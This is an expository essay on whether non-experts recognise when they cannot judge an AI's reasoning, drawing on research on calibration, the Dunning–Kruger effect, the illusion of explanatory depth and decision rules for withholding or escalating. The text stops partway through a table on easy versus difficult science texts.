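# Whether non-experts know when they cannot judge an AI's reasoning

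## What it means to know that you cannot judge

AI systems answer questions in medicine, law, engineering and science, and many show steps of reasoning along with the answer. Readers must decide what to do with the answer, often without the training to check it. They can go wrong by reaching a false verdict, or by giving any verdict when they should have admitted that the question was beyond them. Metacognition is psychologists' term for a person's judgment of their own knowledge, understanding or performance. A novice is a person who lacks the knowledge to settle a particular question unaided, so a surgeon is a novice on most points of tax law.

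A reader who studied no chemistry at university might have to judge an AI system's answer to the question of what mainly forms when sodium methoxide, dissolved in methanol, reacts with 2-bromo-2-methylpropane. The system answers that an ether forms. It reasons that methoxide readily attacks carbon atoms with a slight positive charge, that bromide breaks away from carbon easily, and that the methoxide therefore takes the bromide's place. The reader can follow every sentence, and if she looks up the first two claims she will find that they are true. But the answer is wrong, because the carbon atom bonded to the bromine is also bonded to three methyl groups, which block the methoxide's approach. The methoxide removes a hydrogen ion instead, the bromide leaves, and the main product is the gas 2-methylpropene. The system's steps do not mention the crowding, and a reader who never learned to look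 for it will not notice the omission.

### Three judgments and four responses

The reader in this scene has to judge whether the answer is right, how sure she is of her verdict, and whether she is able to tell. The first is a question about chemistry, the second about her confidence, and the third about whether she knows enough for this problem. A person's confidence doesn't always match their ability to tell. A trained chemist may be well able to judge a reaction and still be only 70% sure, because the case is a close one. The novice may be 90% sure because the steps read smoothly. And a person who knows that the system gets 95 of every 100 such questions right can be 95% sure of an answer without following any of the reasoning. Her confidence is then sound, but it comes from the system's record and not from judging the chemistry.

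Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, make a similar distinction for people who solve problems themselves. They separate final confidence, which is how likely a person feels her answer is to be correct, from the judgment of solvability, which is how likely she feels it is that she or anyone else can solve the problem. They also separate monitoring, which is keeping track of how well one's thinking is going, from control, which is acting on that information. They compare this to a thermostat, which measures the temperature and can signal the furnace to start or stop. Heating can fail because the thermostat misreads the temperature or because the furnace does not respond to a correct reading. Similarly, a novice may have no usable sense of her limits, or may have one and answer anyway.

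A reader can respond to an AI's answer in four ways. She can accept it or reject it, and both are verdicts. She can withhold, which means giving no verdict, for example by saying "I don't know"; researchers also call this abstention or opting out. Or she can escalate, which means passing the question to a more competent person or process. Withholding leaves the question open, while escalation takes someone else's time and is worthwhile only if that person or process can do better. Accepting a wrong answer is a false acceptance, and the false acceptance rate is the share of wrong answers that people accept.

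*It's Time to Opt Out* (Ackerman, 2026) uses the term control sensitivity, taken from earlier memory research, for the correlation within one person between confidence and the decision to submit an answer or opt out. Control sensitivity is high when the answers a person withholds are nearly always the ones she feels least sure of. A person can have high control sensitivity and poor judgment, because it measures only whether she acts on her confidence, not whether that confidence is justified.

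### Kinds of displayed reasoning

Displayed reasoning is any text presented with an AI's answer as the grounds for it. It can be a reasoning trace (the text a model generates before its answer), a summary of a trace, or a post-hoc explanation. A post-hoc explanation is a justification that the model generates after its answer, and it does not record how the model reached that answer.

How much of a model's reasoning readers can see depends on the developer. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, once showed the raw trace because it thought that people who could observe it would find the answers easier to understand and check. According to *Thinking*, Anthropic's guide for programmers, no setting in the programming interface now returns the raw trace. Programmers can get at most a summary written by a different model, and the newer models return no reasoning text by default. In the guide's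 example, which finds the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462, the reader sees a terse summary listing three divisions and an answer explaining the method in prose, but not the trace itself.

A reader can treat a model's written reasoning as a record of how the model reached its answer, or as an argument that the answer is right. To judge the answer, she has to assess the argument. A valid derivation written after the fact supports its conclusion whatever happened inside the model, while a faithful record of the model's reasoning can contain a serious mistake. With either kind of text, a novice can follow the sentences without being able to tell whether the argument holds. Following them may even strengthen the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people believe they understand how something works better than they do until someone asks them to explain it.

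### Calibration, sensitivity and self-estimate

Researchers measure people's knowledge of their own limits in three main ways, and the measures do not stand in for one another.

Calibration is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of verdicts that are right. A person who states 80% confidence in each of many verdicts is well calibrated if 80% of them are right. *How to measure metacognition* (Fleming and Lau, 2014) gives the usual index, which is the squared gap between stated confidence and the share right at each confidence level, averaged over all verdicts. Zero is perfect calibration, and larger values are worse.

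Sensitivity is how well a person's confidence separates her right judgments from her wrong ones. A common index is the chance that she was more confident in a randomly chosen right judgment than in a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. It runs from 0.5, where her confidence doesn't help distinguish right judgments from wrong ones, to 1, where she was more confident in every right judgment than in any wrong one. Sensitivity doesn't depend on how high her confidence is overall. *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI* (Servajean and Servajean, 2026) gives the example of a person who is 100% sure whenever she is right and 99% sure whenever she is wrong, and who therefore has perfect sensitivity but very poor calibration.

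A self-estimate is a person's guess at her overall score or rank on a task, such as "I got seven out of ten" or "I did better than most". Some papers, such as the review *Metacognition and metacognitive monitoring in aging*, treat a guessed score as another measure of calibration, but it gives much less information than a rating for each verdict. Opposite errors can cancel out, so a person who wrongly trusts three of her bad verdicts and wrongly doubts three of her good ones will still guess her score correctly. Fleming and Lau object more generally that a single rating cannot show whether a poor self-estimate comes from a habit of rating oneself highly or from an inability to notice one's errors. This matters for interpreting the Dunning–Kruger effect, the disputed finding that low performers overestimate themselves most, because the first evidence for it came from such one-off ratings.

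Overconfidence takes several forms. Barone, Selvaggi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, distinguish overestimating one's own performance, ranking oneself too high relative to peers, and being too certain of one's beliefs. They add that a surgeon who feels comfortable with a procedure, one who predicts few complications and one who accepts a language model's recommendation are each judging something different. Evidence that people overrate their test scores is therefore not evidence that they accept bad advice, and measuring how often they accept it may not show how they judged their own ability.

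Fleming and Lau point out that a person who performs at chance on a two-way choice cannot tell her right answers from her wrong ones, because the right ones are lucky guesses. A novice who faces only questions far beyond her likewise has no better verdicts to pick out, though she can know that the whole set is beyond her. Sensitivity becomes useful when some questions are within her reach and others are not, and she has to notice which are which.

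### When to withhold and when to escalate

Suppose a right verdict brings a gain G, a wrong one a loss L, and withholding brings nothing. If p is the chance that the verdict is right, then giving it is worth pG − (1 − p)L on average. That is more than zero exactly when

p > L/(G + L).

With a gain of 1 and a loss of 3, the threshold is 0.75. The rule goes back to one that Chow published in 1970 for automatic classifiers. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) notes that applying it requires knowing only which side of the threshold p falls on, not its exact value. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, chances of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. A novice therefore only needs to know when her doubt is too large.

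The same threshold appears in a proposal for testing language models. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) suggests telling a model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a target t, deducting t/(1 − t) points for a mistake and giving no points for "I don't know". At a target of 0.75 the penalty is 3, as in the example above (the paper prints 2, which does not fit its own formula). The paper also proves that abstaining is never the best response when wrong answers carry no penalty. The same applies to people. Anyone choosing between "right" and "wrong" can get a 50% chance of being right by tossing a coin, so withholding judgment is worthwhile only if an error loses more than a right verdict gains. When errors carry no penalty, always answering doesn't show whether a person knows her limits.

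The rule assumes that withholding judgment has no downside, but outside a test it often has one, such as delay or embarrassment. If withholding carries a penalty w, the threshold falls to (L − w)/(G + L). With a gain G of 1, a loss L of 3 and a penalty w of 1, it falls from 0.75 to 0.5.

For escalation, let q be the chance that the expert is right on the question and c the cost of asking. Passing the question on is worth qG − (1 − q)L − c, and this beats giving one's own verdict when

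p < q − c/(G + L).

*When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) gives the same rule for a classifier that can call on another: defer if the expected reduction in error exceeds the cost of the call. If the call is free, the rule becomes to defer whenever the expert is more likely to be right than the classifier, which is the form in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026).

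When someone can either withhold or ask an expert, the higher of the two thresholds applies. The gain is still 1 point and the loss 3, and the expert is right 95% of the time. If asking deducts 0.4 points, the escalation threshold is 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85. That is above the withholding threshold of 0.75, so anyone less than 85% sure should ask, and nobody should withhold. If asking deducts 1 point, the escalation threshold falls to 0.70. Asking then loses 0.2 points on average, so anyone less than 75% sure does better to withhold.

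### Two readers with the same score

Two readers, Ruth and Tom, each assess ten AI answers. If they gave a verdict on all ten, each would be right on six and wrong on four. A right verdict earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and withholding a verdict earns nothing, so both should give a verdict only when they are more than 75% sure.

| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the six right verdicts | 90% | 90% |
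| Confidence in the four wrong verdicts | 90% | 50% |
| Verdicts given | 10 | 6 |
| Verdicts withheld | 0 | 4 |
| Sensitivity (0.5 is none, 1 is perfect) | 0.5 | 1 |
| Score | 6 − 12 = −6 | +6 |

Ruth and Tom know the same amount about the questions, and both follow the rule. The twelve-point difference between them comes entirely from Tom doubting the verdicts he should doubt.

Calibration does not explain the difference. On average Ruth is 90% sure and 60% right, while Tom is 74% sure and 60% right, so Tom's average confidence is closer to his accuracy. But Ruth does slightly better on the squared-gap index, with 0.09 against Tom's 0.106, because Tom was 50% sure of four verdicts and all four were wrong. If somebody tells Ruth that she usually gets six in ten right, and she lowers her confidence to 60% throughout, her calibration and her self-estimate both become perfect. She then withholds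 all ten verdicts and scores 0, which is better than −6 but leaves her with no answers. If she can consult the expert for a deduction of 0.4 points per question, she should refer all ten questions and can expect 4 points. Tom should refer only his four doubtful ones and can expect 7.6.

Sensitivity is not enough either. Fleming and Lau describe a person who is 90% sure of each right answer, 80% sure of each error, and right 60% of the time. Her confidence perfectly separates her errors from her successes, but it is always above 75%. She would answer all ten of Ruth and Tom's questions and score −6, like Ruth, unless she learned to withhold her answer when she felt 80% sure. The withholding rule works only if a person's confidence falls below the threshold when her verdict is wrong.

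### Supervising systems that know more than their supervisors

People who supervise AI systems face this problem as part of their work. Servajean and Servajean describe an arrangement in which a system makes recommendations and a human approves, refines or ignores them, as when software flags an abnormality in a scan and a radiologist draws the final conclusion. This arrangement relies on the human to catch errors, but the more the system knows, the more often the human is a novice on the question. A supervisor like Ruth approves errors, and anyone who reads the file later will think that somebody checked. A supervisor like Tom approves fewer outputs, but his approvals are better evidence that an output is correct, and his refusals show where an expert's time would be best spent. Referring a question to an expert helps only if the expert is more likely to be right than the supervisor, by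 enough to justify asking. On questions where the system knows more than every available person, there may be no such expert, and a supervisor who recognises that she cannot judge can then only withhold approval or find another way to test the answer.

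## Psychology experiments on low performers' self-estimates

The Dunning–Kruger effect takes its name from four studies of Cornell University undergraduates that Kruger and Dunning reported in *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (1999). The students took a test and then guessed their percentile rank, where 50 is average and 99 is the top. In three of the studies, they also guessed how many questions they had got right.

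In the first study, students rated how funny 30 jokes were, and the psychologists scored the students by how closely their ratings matched those of professional comedians. The second study used 20 logic questions from a preparation guide for the American law school entrance test, the third used 20 grammar questions, and the fourth used ten logic puzzles about cards. In each study, the psychologists split the students into quarters by score and compared each quarter's average guess with its average result.

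| Test | Students | Bottom quarter's rank | Bottom quarter's guess | Top quarter's rank | Top quarter's guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jokes | 65 | 12 | 58 | top quarter | too low |
| Law school logic | 45 | 12 | 62 | 86 | 68 |
| Grammar | 84 | 10 | 61 | 89 | 70 |
| Card puzzles | 140 | 13 | 53 | 90 | 79 |

The students' guesses about jokes were about their general ability to recognise what is funny, while their other guesses were about the test they had just taken. Low scorers misjudged their raw scores as well as their ranks. On the law school questions, the bottom quarter thought they had answered 14.2 out of 20 correctly, on average, but had actually answered 9.6. On the card puzzles, they thought they had solved 5.5 out of 10 but had solved 0.3.

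### The claim that doing and checking need the same skill

Kruger and Dunning explained the pattern by arguing that, in many subjects, people need the same knowledge to do a task well and to see that they have done it badly. Someone who doesn't know a rule of grammar will break it, and won't notice the mistake when rereading the sentence. They called this a dual burden. Their explanation fitted earlier research in which beginners judged the difficulty of physics problems less accurately than experts did.

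Four to six weeks after the grammar test in the 1999 studies, students from the bottom and top quarters returned and each marked five other students' tests. This is the closest those studies came to a novice judging an AI's answer, because the students were assessing someone else's work. The bottom quarter's marks correlated with the real scores at 0.37 on average, and the top quarter's at 0.66. Summed over the five tests, the bottom quarter's marks were off by 17.4 questions and the top quarter's by 9.2. The students then looked at their own tests again and re-rated themselves. Top scorers raised their guessed rank, apparently because they had assumed that everyone else had also found the test easy. Bottom scorers did not lower theirs, even though they had just read better work than their own.

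The other test used the card puzzles. Each puzzle shows four cards, such as A, 7, B and 4, and states a rule, such as that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The student says which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is A and 4, because an even number behind the A or a vowel behind the 4 would break the rule. A student who picks A and 7 can give a reason for each choice. She may never realise that turning over the 7 is useless, since the rule allows anything behind an odd number.

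After the students had taken the test and guessed their scores, 70 of them, chosen at random, read a short training packet on how to test such rules. The other 70 spent about ten minutes on an unrelated task. Everyone then went back through their own answers and marked each one as right or wrong. In the bottom quarter, the trained students marked 9.3 of their 10 answers correctly, and the untrained students only 3.5. These trained students lowered their estimated score from 5.3 to 1.0, and their guessed rank from the 51st percentile to the 32nd, which was still too high. The untrained students raised their estimated score from 5.8 to 6.3.

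The 3.5 is worse than the 5 that coin-tossing would give on average. These students got almost every puzzle wrong, so anyone who marked all ten answers as wrong would have scored about 9.7. Instead they approved most of their errors, as people do when they apply the same mistaken rule throughout. This is strong evidence that someone can be wrong nearly every time without suspecting it, but weaker evidence that low scorers have a special defect. The packet in effect taught students how to mark a test they had just taken, and anyone who had used the wrong method would have learned the same thing from it. The bottom scorers recognised their errors only after they had acquired the skill, and by then they were no longer novices on these puzzles.

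Kruger and Dunning also set limits on the claim. Most people know they can't translate Slovenian proverbs or rebuild an eight-cylinder engine, and they overestimate themselves only when they know enough to think they can produce an answer. The claim also fails for skills like golf, where a player who understands good technique but can't carry it out can still see how bad her shot was. By "incompetent" Kruger and Dunning meant only less competent than one's peers on the test, who were students at a selective university. The studies therefore concern questions that look answerable. An AI's displayed reasoning might make a question look answerable to someone who could not have begun it herself, but Kruger and Dunning did not test this.

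### Regression to the mean and a shared optimism

A test score reflects luck as well as skill. Suppose a student who usually gets 12 out of 20 guesses that she got 12. If she scores 9 on a bad day, she counts as a low scorer who overestimated herself by three. If she scores 15 on a good day, she counts as a high scorer who underestimated herself by three. Her guess was a fair description of her ability both times. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to go with less extreme values on any other measure that does not perfectly track them. It affects the quartile plot because researchers use the same score both to sort people and to calculate their error. The British Psychological Society's *The persistent irony of the Dunning-Kruger Effect* describes this as double dipping.

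The same flaw appears in studies of professionals. Barone and colleagues describe an experiment by Porto and colleagues in which 40 first-year surgical residents removed a pig's gallbladder by keyhole surgery. The lowest-rated quarter overrated their own work and the highest-rated quarter underrated theirs. But the experiment used the same outside ratings to sort the residents into quarters and to measure how far off their self-ratings were, so the pattern can't show why they misjudged themselves.

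Kruger and Dunning had anticipated the objection. They accepted that some regression was inevitable, but argued that regression alone would make the top and bottom quarters equally wrong, whereas their bottom quarter's error was nearly four times their top quarter's. Krueger and Mueller (2002), in *Unskilled, unaware, or both?*, replied that regression combines with people's general tendency to believe they are better than average, and that the two together make the bottom quarter's errors larger than the top quarter's. (Joachim Krueger is a different psychologist from Justin Kruger.)

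The bottom quarter of any group runs from the 0th to the 25th percentile, so its average percentile is 12.5. The other quarters average 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5. The table gives each quarter's error under four hypothetical patterns of guessing.

| Quarter (average rank) | Everyone guesses 50 | Everyone guesses 65 | Everyone guesses 35 | Guesses average 65 and rise one point for every three points of rank |
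|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bottom (12.5) | +37.5 | +52.5 | +22.5 | +40 |
| Second (37.5) | +12.5 | +27.5 | −2.5 | +23.3 |
| Third (62.5) | −12.5 | +2.5 | −27.5 | +6.7 |
| Top (87.5) | −37.5 | −22.5 | −52.5 | −10 |

If everyone guesses the 50th percentile, the bottom and top quarters err by the same amount. If everyone guesses the 65th, the bottom quarter overestimates by 52.5 points and the top quarter underestimates by only 22.5. In the last column, everyone has the same modest insight and the same optimism. The bottom quarter's error is then four times the top quarter's, and their guesses of 52.5 and 77.5 are close to the students' guesses of 53 and 79 on the card puzzles. So these unequal errors don't show that low scorers judge themselves by a worse process than other people.

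But when everyone guesses 65, nobody has any insight into their rank. The third quarter is only 2.5 points out because its members happen to rank near 65. Real people came close to this on the law school questions, where the bottom quarter thought they had 14.2 answers right and the top quarter thought they had 14.0. Calling the quartile pattern an artefact therefore gives no reassurance about low scorers. It means that the plot can't show whether they are worse than others at judging their own performance, and it leaves open the possibility that hardly anyone can do it.

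Krueger and Mueller found in a replication that the errors were no longer lopsided once they statistically removed either regression to the mean or people's belief that they are better than average. They also found no evidence that any of the skills they measured explained the link between low scores and inflated guesses. This second finding conflicts with the 1999 card study, in which how accurately students marked their own answers predicted how much they overestimated themselves, even among students with the same score. Kruger and Dunning replied that they had re-analysed their original data and that regression did not adequately explain the results.

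Gignac and Zajenkowski (2020) asked members of the general public, rather than students, to judge their own intelligence. If low scorers were especially bad at judging themselves, their guesses should scatter more widely than those of high scorers, and the line relating guesses to scores should bend. The researchers tested for both and found much less support for the effect than the original paper had reported. Scatter and curvature are better evidence than the quartile plot because neither appears when everyone makes the same guess, however optimistic.

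### Difficulty, motivation and the reply of 2008

Burson, Larrick and Klayman (2006) argued that the direction of people's errors depends on how hard the task feels. When a task feels easy, nearly everyone guesses a high rank, so the low scorers make the largest errors. When it feels hard, nearly everyone guesses a low rank. If everyone guesses the 35th percentile, as in the third pattern in the table, the top quarter is off by an average of 52.5 points and the bottom quarter by only 22.5. On their harder tasks, Burson and colleagues found that the best performers misjudged their rank more than the worst did. The gap between low and high scorers' errors thus depends partly on the test, and it may disappear among people who use AI on a task.

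Ehrlinger and colleagues, including Kruger and Dunning, replied in *Why the Unskilled Are Unaware* (2008). According to Jansen, Rafferty and Griffiths's *A rational model of the Dunning–Kruger effect* (2021), Ehrlinger's team ran further studies in more realistic settings, added a meta-analysis, corrected for measurement error, and concluded that the original explanation still fitted best. The correction accounts for luck in the test scores, but not for an optimistic guess about their own performance that people at every skill level share, because that guess would remain even if the test measured skill perfectly.

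People may also overrate themselves because they want to. In *Unskilled and Don't Want to Be Aware of It*, Kim, Chiu and Bregant (2015) varied how personally relevant a task involving visual puns seemed, but only after participants had finished it, so the change could not affect their performance. Low performers overestimated themselves less when the task seemed less relevant. But Jansen and colleagues note that in earlier research, including the 2008 paper, paying people for accurate estimates did not make their estimates more accurate. Vanity may add to the overestimate, but if people could see their errors and were only hiding them, payment should have made their estimates more accurate.

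### A rational guesser with poor evidence

Jansen and colleagues asked what a sensible person would conclude about her own score if she reasoned by Bayes' rule, which combines what she believed beforehand with what she has since observed. She begins with a belief about her ability, θ, and a belief about how hard the questions are, β. In the simplest version, with s = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β)) as her chance of getting a question right, the chance that she believes she got it right is

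(1 − ε)s + ε(1 − s).

Here ε is the chance that she misjudges whether her answer was right. If ε is 0, she always knows, and if it is 0.5, her judgment is no better than a coin toss. For multiple-choice tests, the model also accounts for lucky guesses.

Even when ε is 0, the simulated low scorers overestimate themselves and the high scorers underestimate themselves. A person who expected to do fairly well and did badly on ten questions will reasonably conclude that her ability is somewhere in between. In the model, a more optimistic starting belief raises everybody's estimate. A larger ε flattens the line, so people with very different scores make more similar guesses, because taking the test gives them less information.

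To test whether ε is the same for everyone, Jansen and colleagues repeated the grammar and law school logic studies online, with 3,515 and 3,543 people in the final analyses. A model in which ε falls as the score rises fitted better on both tests than one in which ε is constant. On grammar, the best fit put ε at 0.45 for someone who got nothing right and 0.35 for someone who got everything right. On logic, it fell from 0.5 to 0.35. This means low scorers learned less from taking the test. When the researchers grouped people into quarters, as earlier papers had done, the two models made indistinguishable predictions, so they needed to compare thousands of people score by score to see the difference.

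The difference between low and high scorers in how well they judge their own answers is fairly small compared with how poorly everyone judges them. Using the grammar estimates, if two people simply count the answers they believe are right, someone with 4 right out of 20 (ε = 0.43) would count about 9, and someone with 16 right (ε = 0.37) would count between 11 and 12. Their counts would differ by fewer than three questions, although their true scores differ by 12.

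The estimates of ε are also indirect. Participants did not say which of their answers they thought were right, and Jansen and colleagues inferred ε from each person's single guess at the total. They acknowledge that changing how firmly people hold their starting beliefs would produce similar curves. They also had few participants with very high or very low scores, where the two models differ most.

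### Confidence in each answer

A direct test asks people how sure they are of each answer and compares the results across skill levels. *Skill and self-knowledge* (McIntosh, Moore and colleagues, 2022) did this with 151 university students and graduates. Each puzzle showed a three-by-three grid of shapes with one missing and two candidates to replace it. Participants first attempted 48 puzzles that measured their skill. They then attempted 90 more and rated their confidence in each of these answers from 1 to 4. Using separate puzzles to rank people and to measure their errors largely removed the double dipping.

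McIntosh and colleagues measured sensitivity in the same units as performance on the puzzles. They could then divide sensitivity by performance to get metacognitive efficiency, the share of the information behind a person's answers that her confidence also uses. If two people have equal efficiency, the one who knows less will have less sensitive confidence.

Poor performers had lower sensitivity, so their confidence was a worse guide to which of their answers were wrong. Their efficiency was unrelated to their performance. They were also less confident on average than good performers, contrary to the popular stereotype. When McIntosh and colleagues modelled the familiar quartile pattern, they found that nearly all of it came from the scores themselves and very little from differences in self-knowledge. Their earlier experiment on simpler skills, such as pointing at a dot or remembering where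 it had been, gave much the same result. They concluded that the pattern is a statistical artefact and that the dual-burden explanation is wrong.

Their results refute the idea that poor self-knowledge causes the inflated guesses. But they fit the premise that people who know less are worse at spotting their own errors, as do the results of Jansen and colleagues. The distinction between sensitivity and efficiency gives little reassurance to a novice deciding whether to trust her verdict. She may use everything she knows and still miss her mistakes because she lacks the knowledge that would reveal them.

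Lower average confidence could still help a non-expert if it is low enough to stop them from giving a verdict. The ratings from 1 to 4 can't show whether it is, because they don't correspond to a probability of being right. However, *Unskilled and unaware*, a 2024 paper on how sure people are of their self-estimates, reports that low performers were more sure of their estimates when those estimates were further off.

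Nobody in the dispute denies that low scorers overestimate themselves on tests that look manageable, but it remains uncertain whether they can tell which questions are beyond them. McIntosh and colleagues deliberately chose puzzles of similar, middling difficulty and told participants to choose an answer even when they felt they were guessing. A test of whether people can recognize questions beyond their ability would mix questions they can answer with others they can't, ask them for the percentage chance that each answer is right, and use a separate set of questions to rank them by skill. It could then show whether weak performers become less confident on the questions they can't answer.

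## Psychology experiments on explanations and the feeling of understanding

The tests in the previous section asked people to judge answers they had worked out themselves. Someone who reads an AI's answer and reasoning is judging an explanation she did not write, and she may take the feeling of understanding it as a sign that she can judge it. Psychologists studied that feeling long before chatbots existed, by asking people how well they understood a device, a text or a scientific claim and then looking for ways to check their answers.

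### Rating, explaining and rating again

Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil, psychologists at Yale University, named the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *Understanding, fast and shallow*, a 2024 paper, describes their procedure. They first taught participants a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants then rated how well they understood how 48 things work, such as a can opener and a zipper. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation, and rated their understanding again.

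Participants rated their understanding lower after writing the explanations than before. A person might rate her understanding of a zipper at 5 because she uses one every day. When she has to write down how it works, she finds that she can explain how the slider pushes the teeth together, but not what holds them together after it passes. Her rating drops because writing made her look for the missing step, not because she knows less than before.

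Rozenblit and Keil warned some participants in advance that they would have to show what they knew, to test whether people had overrated their understanding at first only because they were careless. According to the passage quoted in Skeptophilia's *The illusion of understanding* (2015), the warning made the drop in ratings smaller but did not remove it. So people can correct some of the overestimate when they expect a check, but not all of it until they have tried to explain.

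The drop was much larger for mechanisms than for other kinds of knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil also tested facts (such as national capitals), narratives (such as film plots) and procedures (such as how to cook pasta). Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, describe the illusion as absent for procedures and greatly diminished for facts and narratives. This makes sense if people check their knowledge by trying to retrieve the answer. Someone who doesn't know the capital of Australia finds out as soon as she tries to name it, but someone who half understands a lock can picture the key turning and the bolt moving, and feel that she understands it fully. Keil (2003), in *Folkscience*, attributed the illusion to properties of explanatory understanding that other forms of knowledge don't share.

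Mills and Keil (2004), in *Knowing the limits of one's understanding*, studied children in kindergarten, second grade and fourth grade. The second and fourth graders overrated their understanding of devices but not of procedures. Even adults with expertise can overrate how well they could explain topics from their own degree subject, apparently because they don't notice how much detail they have forgotten.

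An AI's displayed reasoning usually explains why something is so, and that is the kind of knowledge people overrate most. But the ratings need careful interpretation. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, another 2024 paper, points out that "How does this work?" is ambiguous. Someone trying to pair a phone with a Bluetooth speaker wants to know which buttons to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a participant who rates her understanding of a zipper at 5 may be accurately reporting that she knows how to use it. The paper found that people rate their understanding lower when the question is put in terms of mechanism. Part of the drop in ratings after participants try to explain something may therefore come from discovering which kind of understanding the researchers meant.

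A different objection is that people's confidence can rest on other people's knowledge. *Too humble for words*, a 2023 paper, argues that people depend heavily on such knowledge and sense this without stating it to themselves. In experiments it reviews, people rated their own ability to explain a natural phenomenon higher when researchers told them that experts understood it. A person who believes that vaccines work because doctors say so has a good reason for her belief, even if she can't describe an immune response. Making her try to describe one may lower her confidence in something she was right to be confident about. The same applies to a reader who trusts an AI system because it has a good record.

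People who discover that they understand something less well than they thought may not change their views about it. Philip Fernbach and colleagues asked people to explain in detail how political policies would work. According to their abstract, reproduced in Kling's *The Illusion of Explanatory Depth*, this exposed people's illusion of understanding and made their views more moderate. Listing reasons for a preference did not have these effects, probably because people can give reasons without knowing how the policy is supposed to work. Crawford and Ruscio (2021) then ran preregistered replications, publishing their plans before collecting data. Their participants also reported understanding the policies less well after explaining them, but their positions did not become less extreme.

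Students in a 2021 experiment, *Does increasing social presence enhance the effectiveness of writing explanations?*, still overestimated their understanding of material after explaining it. They studied the material and then either recalled it, wrote an explanation, explained it in a chat or explained it aloud. All four groups overestimated how much they understood by between half and nearly nine-tenths of a standard deviation, and the way they had explained it made no reliable difference.

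### Judging how well one has understood a text

In parallel research on metacomprehension, psychologists test whether readers know which texts they have understood. The 2018 paper *Teachers' monitoring of students' text comprehension* describes the usual design, which comes from Arthur Glenberg and William Epstein's work in the 1980s. Participants read several texts, rate how well they understood each one (for example, on a five-point scale), and take a test on each. The researcher then calculates how well each participant's ratings agree with their test scores.

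The usual measure is the Goodman–Kruskal gamma correlation. The researcher takes every pair of texts that differ in both rating and score. If C is the number of pairs in which the reader gave the higher rating to the text she scored better on, and D is the number in which she gave it to the other text, then

gamma = (C − D)/(C + D).

Gamma, a measure of sensitivity, is 1 if she ordered every pair correctly and 0 if she did no better than chance.

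*Cross-linguistic effects of pre-reading prediction, cue encoding, and retrieval interval*, a 2026 paper, reports that average gammas in this research cluster near 0.25 to 0.27. With a gamma of 0.27, a reader orders about 63 or 64 of every 100 pairs correctly, compared with 50 by chance. John Dunlosky and Amanda Lipko had already called readers' accuracy poor in a 2007 review, and the later figures are consistent with that.

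Readers judge their own understanding badly partly because they use the wrong evidence. *Benefits from sketching for improving comprehension monitoring from illustrated texts*, a 2025 study, lists the surface features readers go by, including how familiar or interesting the topic is, how long the text is and how hard its vocabulary looks. Readers can easily notice these features, but it is harder to notice whether they could use the content to answer a new question, because reading does not require them to use it that way.

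The best-known way to improve readers' judgments of their own understanding is to have them test themselves. When adults write a few keywords that capture the essence of each text some time after reading it, the gamma between their judgments and their scores rises to about 0.70, which means they order about 85 of every 100 pairs of texts correctly. For sixth-graders it reaches about 0.40. The delay matters because readers who write keywords immediately can still draw on the text's wording. Later, they can write only what they remember, and if nothing comes to mind, they learn that they didn't take much in.

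Glenberg and Epstein also asked whether training in a field helps readers judge what they have understood. In a 1987 study, they gave texts on physics and music theory to readers with different amounts of training in each. Readers with more training in a field were worse at telling which of that field's texts they had understood. Glenberg and Epstein proposed that readers classify themselves as knowledgeable or not in a subject and base their confidence on that label, rather than on their experience of reading the particular text. Such a label may lead a person to refer every physics question to someone else, but it can't help her identify the physics questions she could have handled or the questions in her own field that she couldn't.

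All of these tests measure whether readers understood a text's claims, so a reader could get full marks on a false text and correctly say that she understood it.

### Easy texts and the wish to consult an expert

The research closest to the situation of a novice reading an AI's answer is about popular science. Lisa Scharrer, a psychologist in Germany, and her colleagues study what readers do after understanding a text on a subject they have no training in. Readers can decide for themselves whether its claim is correct, or they can escalate the decision to an expert.

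Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012), in *The seduction of easiness*, gave non-experts short texts arguing for causal claims about medical issues. Half the texts used many technical terms, and the others replaced those terms with everyday words. Both versions dealt with the same complicated question, so settling it required the same expertise. Yet readers of the easy version agreed more with the claim, were more confident in their own verdict and were less inclined to consult an expert, a pattern known as the easiness effect. The claims were invented, so readers could not have known beforehand whether they were true.

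Alex Fradera, writing for the British Psychological Society, describes a later study by the group in which 73 German participants, aged 34 on average and with a range of educational backgrounds, read real articles. They were more inclined to agree confidently with reports for the general public than with reports for specialists. This also happened when the text came from an obviously unreliable source, so easy wording can make up for a lack of credibility.

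Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021), in *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, give the fullest figures. They recruited students in subjects unrelated to climate science and kept the 43 who strongly believed that humans are the main cause of current climate change. Each student read four texts of about 240 words, supposedly found online, to advise a friend who was writing an essay. Two texts gave a human cause for climate change, such as methane emissions, and two gave a natural cause, such as cycles in the sun's activity. One text of each kind was easy and one was difficult. Between these, the students read texts on vaccination and genetically modified food, which hid the purpose of the experiment.

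After each text, the students rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with its claim and with three statements about how to judge it. The statements were that they could already decide with confidence, that they wanted more information to decide for themselves, and that they wanted to find a competent expert and rely on that person's judgment.

| Average rating (1 to 7) | Human cause, easy text | Human cause, difficult text | Natural cause, easy text | Natural cause, difficult text |
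|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the claim | 5.63 | 4.79 | 3.16 | 2.95 |
| Can decide now | 4.56 | 3.51 | 3.35 | 3.05 |
| Wants to read more, then decide | 5.02 | 5.63 | 5.30 | 5.33 |
| Wants to rely on an expert | 3.88 | 4.86 | 4.67 | 4.40 |
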